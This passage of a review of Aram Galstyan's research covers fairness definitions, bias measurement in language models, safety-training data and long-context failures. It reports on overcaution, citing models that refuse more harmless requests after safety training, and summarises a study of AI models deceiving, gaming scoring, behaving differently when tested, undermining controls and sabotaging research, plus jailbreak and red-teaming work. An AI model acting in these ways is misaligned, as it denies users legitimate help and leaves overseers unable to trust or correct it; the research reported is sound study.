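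The survey describes a loop in which a model learns from data, its output influences what users do, and their behaviour becomes data for the next model. People using a search engine, for example, mostly click on the top results, partly because they are at the top. If the engine treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it will keep the same pages there.

Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 types of bias and place them around this loop. Some arise because the data underrepresent certain groups, as in one public collection of genetic data from 2,399 people, of whom 2,098 were European and 50 were African. Others arise because the data measure the wrong thing. COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether someone will commit another crime, considers a person's earlier arrests and those of their friends and family. Police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests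 there, which makes arrests a poor measure of how dangerous people are.

Data can also mislead when they are complete and accurate. The University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of women than men to its graduate schools, but the gap disappeared or even reversed within departments, an example of Simpson's paradox. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of both sexes. Suppose one department admits 60% of all applicants and another admits 20%. If 80 men apply to the first and 20 to the second, while 20 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, 52 men and 28 women get in, although both departments treat the sexes equally.

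A system can discriminate even if nobody intended it to. The survey describes an advertising system that was supposed to show advertisements for science and engineering jobs to men and women equally. Fewer women saw them because young women are a valuable audience that costs more to reach, and the system was designed to keep costs down.

The loop is more useful than the list of 23 types because it shows why correcting a data set once may not be enough, since the model's own decisions can bring the bias back. Several of the types overlap, as the survey acknowledges, and some, such as mistaking correlation for causation, are errors that can occur in any kind of research.

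### Definitions of fairness that conflict

The survey collects ten definitions of fairness from earlier research. The table illustrates six of them with a model that selects job applicants.

| Definition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The same share of each group is successful |
| Equal opportunity | Qualified applicants have the same chance in each group |
| Equalized odds | Qualified applicants have the same chance in each group, and so do unqualified ones |
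| Test fairness, or calibration | Applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group |
| Fairness through unawareness | The model does not use group membership |
| Counterfactual fairness | An applicant would get the same decision if they belonged to another group |

The first four compare groups, and the last two concern individuals. Unawareness is the easiest to achieve but offers little protection, because other information can reveal a person's group. In the United States, for example, a postcode is often a strong clue to race.

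Suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, with 50 qualified people in the first and 20 in the second. An employer who selects exactly the qualified applicants satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds, since every qualified person is selected and no unqualified person is. But the selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the result violates demographic parity.

The employer could instead achieve parity by selecting 35 people from each group, but 15 qualified people in the first group would lose out to 15 unqualified people in the second. Selecting 50 from each group would also achieve parity and give every qualified person a place. It would still violate equalized odds, because 30 of the 80 unqualified people in the second group would be selected and none of the 50 in the first. A lottery that ignored qualifications would satisfy all three definitions of fairness, so a decision can meet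 them without being sensible.

A harder conflict, which matters for tools such as COMPAS, is that a calibrated risk score can still wrongly flag people in one group much more often than in another. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do. The score is then calibrated, because it means the same thing for everyone. Suppose also that 60 of 100 people in the first group have high scores, but only 20 of 100 in the second. Among people who will not reoffend, 24 of 56 in the first group (43%) have a high score, compared with 8 of 72 in the second (11%).

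Better engineering cannot entirely remove this conflict. The survey cites a proof that calibration is compatible with treating both groups equally, among people who reoffend and among those who do not, only in special cases, such as when predictions are perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate. Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition should depend on the context. They also warn that some definitions can, over time, harm the groups they are meant to protect.

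The survey is less careful about differences it calls "explainable". In a widely used data set, men earn more than women on average and also work longer hours. The authors treat the part of the pay gap that hours explain as acceptable, and say that ignoring hours would discriminate against men. But if women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid care, correcting for hours hides part of the inequality.

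The survey appeared in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2021, and later guides to the subject have drawn on it. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) cites it at least four times. Emilio Ferrara's *Fairness And Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also cites it, though Ferrara is an ISI colleague who worked on SAGE.

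## Work at Amazon, from Alexa to the safety of language models

By March 2022 Galstyan was working for Amazon as well as ISI. His early papers with Amazon colleagues continued the bias survey's research on fairness. From 2023 he wrote increasingly about stopping language models from giving harmful answers.

### His posts at Amazon and USC

The affiliations on his papers are the best evidence of his role at Amazon. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) lists him at both ISI and Amazon Alexa AI-NU, where NU stands for natural understanding. According to *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025), by May 2025 he was in Amazon Nova Responsible AI, which shares its name with the company's Nova language models. In August 2026, *From Interpretability to Control*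 (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) listed him only at Amazon AGI (artificial general intelligence).

The missing ISI affiliation does not mean that he has left USC. The May 2025 paper also omits it, but *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) listed him at both ISI and Amazon five months later.

The papers give neither his job title nor his starting date. Amazon Science's *A quick guide to Amazon's 65-plus papers at this year's ACL* lists him as a co-author of a 2023 paper on evaluating dialogue systems, also without a job title. The profile site me.sh describes him as an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works for the company, usually part-time, while keeping a university post. That fits the double affiliations, but a third-party profile is weak evidence, and it does not show whether he is still an Amazon Scholar.

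USC's pages list different ranks for Galstyan. In May 2024, USC Information Sciences Institute's *Aram Galstyan* listed him as research adjunct professor, research director and distinguished principal scientist, above a biography that called him a research professor. USC Viterbi's *Aram Galstyan* has "Research Professor" in the heading and "Research Associate Professor" in the text. It also lists his physics degree as coming from a medical institute in Yerevan, which is probably a data-entry error. In September 2026, the Information Sciences Institute's biography still listed him as a research associate professor and as current leader of a project in DARPA's Learning with Less Labels programme, which ended in 2023.

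Galstyan has held some kind of research professorship in computer science and a senior post at ISI, and he no longer directs the AI division. His present rank is unclear. Universities often give adjunct titles to people whose main job is elsewhere, so the 2024 title may reflect his work at Amazon, but that is a guess.

### Bias inside a model and bias in its use

Companies usually adapt a general language model to each task. If a test of the general model could predict bias in every model adapted from it, developers could test once instead of many times. Cao and colleagues checked whether such tests could do this, using 19 models, including several versions of BERT and GPT-2, two widely used families at the time.

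They compared two kinds of measurement. Intrinsic ones examine the model itself. One has the model fill the gap in "The [group] is ..." and measures how much naming the group raises the probability of an unpleasant word. Another uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "terrorist" or "hardworking" for an Iranian man, and counts how often the model assigns the stereotype a higher probability.

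Extrinsic measurements examine the finished application. The researchers trained models to detect toxic comments, then counted how often they wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned a particular group. They also had models continue sentences from Wikipedia and used other software to rate the tone of the continuations.

For each measurement, they calculated how much a model's scores varied between groups defined by gender, race or religion, then looked for a correlation across the models. If less biased models led to less biased applications, the correlations would be close to 1. For toxicity and sentiment they ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 of the 24 were negative. The five correlations for stereotypes were weak and not statistically significant.

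Part of the problem was that the tests measured different things. One intrinsic test used pleasant and unpleasant words, while several of the applications dealt with toxic language. When the researchers switched to toxic words, the correlation with toxicity in generated text about gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. Small settings also affected the results. When the researchers raised GPT-2's temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.5 to 1.0, the share of negative sentences rose from 4.6% to 15.6%.

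This is stronger evidence that intrinsic tests are unreliable than that they are useless. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for the writing tests. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the study could easily have missed moderate relationships. Its advice was to choose a measurement close to the intended use.

In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) found the same gap while trying to reduce bias. Umang Gupta, then a doctoral student at ISI, did part of the work as an intern at Amazon Alexa. The paper is about distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a larger "teacher". The student is practical to run on a small device, but it also learns the teacher's stereotypes.

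The team used a dictionary to swap gendered words, so that "she" became "he" and "mother" became "father". They added the swapped sentences to the training text, and also ran both versions of each sentence through the teacher and merged its predictions. Suppose the teacher gives "nurse" a 10% chance after "She works as a" and 2% after "He works as a". In the version of the method that worked best, the student learns from the higher figure in both cases, after all the probabilities are adjusted to add up to 100%.

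To test the result, the researchers had the models complete 10,195 sentence openings about 18 groups of professions. Software sorted the completions into male-leaning, female-leaning and neutral. Each group's score is the smaller gendered count divided by the larger, so 30 female-leaning and 60 male-leaning completions score 0.5, and equal counts score 1.

The teacher averaged 0.56 and an ordinary student 0.49, so distillation had made the bias slightly worse. Merging the predictions raised the student's score to 0.57, adding the swapped sentences raised it to 0.75, and doing both raised it to 0.90. The model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. A simpler method, distilling the model as usual and then training it further on the original and swapped sentences, did almost as well, with a score of 0.87.

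The improvement did not carry over to other tasks. The researchers used the models to guess professions from biographies and compared how often the models were right for men and for women. The gap was about 10 percentage points for every model, whether or not the team had tried to reduce its bias. Deleting gendered words from the biographies reduced the gap to less than 7 points. On three tests of gender associations inside the model, the student that wrote the most balanced text was more biased than the ordinary student.

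### Generating data for safety training

Galstyan also worked on more ordinary problems for a voice assistant, such as learning from mislabelled requests. From 2023 he and his Amazon colleagues published several papers on automated red-teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. Developers also need examples of how the model should respond to such prompts.

Language models can write these examples cheaply, but the results tend to be repetitive. Self-Instruct, a common method, gives a model a few examples from a pool, has it write a new one and adds that to the pool. The model never works from the whole pool, so it may write a hundred questions about weapons and none about bullying.

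Fei Wang, Ninareh Mehrabi and four co-authors, including Galstyan, proposed a remedy in *Data Advisor* (2024). A language model summarises what the collection covers, updates the summary as new examples come in, and uses it to identify a gap, such as cyberbullying. The generator receives this gap as an instruction and writes a prompt to fill it, for example about spreading rumours online.

The team generated 10,000 prompts with each method, using the same model, and had a safety-trained model write the answers. They added 9,000 general examples and trained three small models, Mistral, Llama 2 and Falcon, on the mixture. On a test of 550 harmful questions, the original models gave safe answers 26% to 47% of the time. Self-Instruct raised this by an average of 41.5 percentage points and Data Advisor by 51.6. On a second test, which had 700 questions, the gains were 26.7 and 31.3 points. The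 Data Advisor models also scored 1.6 points higher than the Self-Instruct models on multiple-choice questions about general subjects.

The Data Advisor prompts were also more varied, with 91.8% of their eight-word sequences distinct, compared with less than 42% for Self-Instruct.

Without the general examples, a Mistral model gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but its score on general questions fell by 16.9 points. The safety score can also mislead, because a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score. Multiple-choice questions do not test whether a model also refuses harmless requests. Some of the same researchers published a method the next year that included a test for such refusals.

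### Reasoning from written policies

Some developers now train models to reason about safety rules before they answer. This requires examples that contain the reasoning as well as the answer, which are slow and expensive for people to write. Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues used a method called AIDSAFE, in which language models produce the examples through discussion.

The team wrote five short policies. Four prohibit hateful or violent content, fraud, physical harm and illegal activity, and the fifth requires the model to be helpful and respectful. For each user request, one agent lists the possible intentions, harmless and harmful, and another drafts reasoning and an answer. Two agents then take turns correcting and extending the draft until they agree or reach a limit on the number of rounds. Another agent removes reasoning that is repetitive, deceptive or violates the policies. The team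 used one model, Mixtral 8x22B, for all the agents.

Discussion mainly improved the reasoning's faithfulness to the policies. Another model rated this at 4.27 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.85 for reasoning that Mixtral wrote in one attempt. Ratings for relevance, coherence and completeness barely changed.

The team then trained two small models on 9,000 examples, about half of them related to safety. For comparison, they trained the same models on safe answers without reasoning. The table shows percentages, and higher is better in every row. Jailbreaks are prompts that disguise a harmful request, and the training data contained none.

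| Model and test | Before training | Ordinary answers | AIDSAFE examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B: safe replies to harmful requests from real users | 31.0 | 33.5 | 86.0 |
| Mistral 7B: safe replies to jailbreaks | 51.1 | 67.0 | 94.0 |
| Mistral 7B: harmless requests not refused | 98.8 | 87.6 | 91.8 |
| Mistral 7B: general questions answered correctly | 35.4 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: safe replies to harmful requests from real users | 95.5 | 59.4 | 96.5 |
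| Qwen 2.5 7B: safe replies to jailbreaks | 72.8 | 59.5 | 95.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: harmless requests not refused | 99.2 | 98.0 | 93.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B: general questions answered correctly | 75.8 | 55.7 | 60.5 |

The gains against jailbreaks are large for both models. Qwen had already gone through safety training, and further training on ordinary answers made it less safe, but training on the AIDSAFE examples did not.

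After retraining, Qwen scored 15 points lower on general questions and refused eight times as many harmless requests as before. Kumarage and colleagues describe the models' loss of usefulness as minimal, which is fair for Mistral but not for Qwen. Qwen's score on general questions fell even further when it was trained on ordinary answers, so the retraining itself may have caused most of the loss.

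Models trained on reasoning that Mixtral wrote in one attempt, without discussion between agents, were about as safe as models trained on reasoning from those discussions, but they refused more harmless requests. According to the paper, agents with very strict safety training may refuse to discuss a harmful request at all, which leaves the training example unfinished.

A later stage of training requires examples of bad reasoning to contrast with good reasoning, but the newly trained models rarely produced bad reasoning. The team therefore added an "ear-whisperer", a model that inserts misleading beliefs into the prompt. The resulting reasoning was clearly worse, as intended, although the method works less well on models with strong safety training.

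### Deception and other strategic risks

These methods deal mostly with harmful requests from users. In April 2026 Galstyan and nine colleagues turned to harmful behaviour that a model might adopt to serve its own objectives. Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, divide such behaviour into seven categories:

- exploiting flaws in the way a task is scored
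- deception
- behaving differently during tests
- undermining controls
- sabotaging research
- slanting the information that human decision-makers receive
- manipulating the systems that will replace the model

They tested 11 openly available models on 1,052 invented scenarios. Another model checked the answers and reasoning for signs of these behaviours, and found enough signs to count in 14% to 73% of scenarios, depending on the model tested. Newer models did much better than older ones from the same developer. The researchers caution that this could mean the newer models are safer or that they recognise when someone is testing them.

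### Why long inputs cause mistakes

Galstyan's other main subject at Amazon is making language models faster and better with long texts. Many researchers had assumed that models fail on long inputs because they cannot find the relevant passage. Du and colleagues tested this by inserting thousands of irrelevant words between the facts and the question in short problems in mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They separately asked the model to repeat the facts and the question exactly.

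With inputs of 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Llama 3.1 8B repeated everything correctly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across the experiments, the drops ranged from 13.9% to 85%. Performance also fell when the researchers used blank spaces instead of text as filler, and even when they prevented the model from taking the filler into account. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly calculated that x2 was 100, then responded that the value of x2 was unknown.

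The effect varies widely between models. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 percentage points on any task, and Gemini got better at mathematics. To reduce the losses, the researchers have the model copy out the relevant passage and then answer from a new, short prompt that contains only the passage and the question. This improved GPT-4o's results on a standard test of long inputs by up to 4%.

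### Colleagues, workshops and his own views

Galstyan's most frequent co-author at Amazon is probably Rahul Gupta. The publication list of USC's Information Sciences Institute includes more than 20 entries they have shared since 2022. Kai-Wei Chang, who has worked at Amazon and the University of California, Los Angeles, co-wrote most of the same papers. Richard Zemel worked with them on fairness, red-teaming and AIDSAFE. Anoop Kumar wrote with Galstyan mainly about understanding spoken requests and correcting models after training, and the two are among the inventors on two US patents from 2025. Mehrabi had moved from Amazon to Meta by August 2026.

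Several of them also organise TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language technology held every year since 2021 alongside conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). Galstyan co-edited its proceedings in 2022 and 2024 and is one of 12 editors of *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP (TrustNLP 2025)* (2025), where his name appears as "Galystan". The ACL scheduled the sixth workshop for July 4, 2026, in San Diego.

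In their review of the workshop's first six years, Rahul Gupta, Galstyan and 11 others sorted its 144 published papers by subject. Fairness came up every year. Truthfulness was absent in 2021 and 2022 but became the most common subject overall, with 38 papers. Papers on ethics and safety rose from none in 2021 to nine in 2026. One author made the final decision on each paper after comparing their classification with those of two language models. Agreement was lowest on ethics and safety, so those figures are the least certain.

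Galstyan's own opinions on AI risk are harder to establish. His biographies at ISI and USC describe his research but do not discuss risk or regulation. USC's news articles quote him on the performance of SAGE and on awards to colleagues.

The joint papers do take positions. In one, Kumarage, Bauer and their co-authors argue that developers should not treat a fixed set of tests as sufficient evidence that a model is safe. Galstyan signed on to this argument as the eighth of ten authors, but that does not show how serious he thinks the risks are or what rules, if any, he would support.
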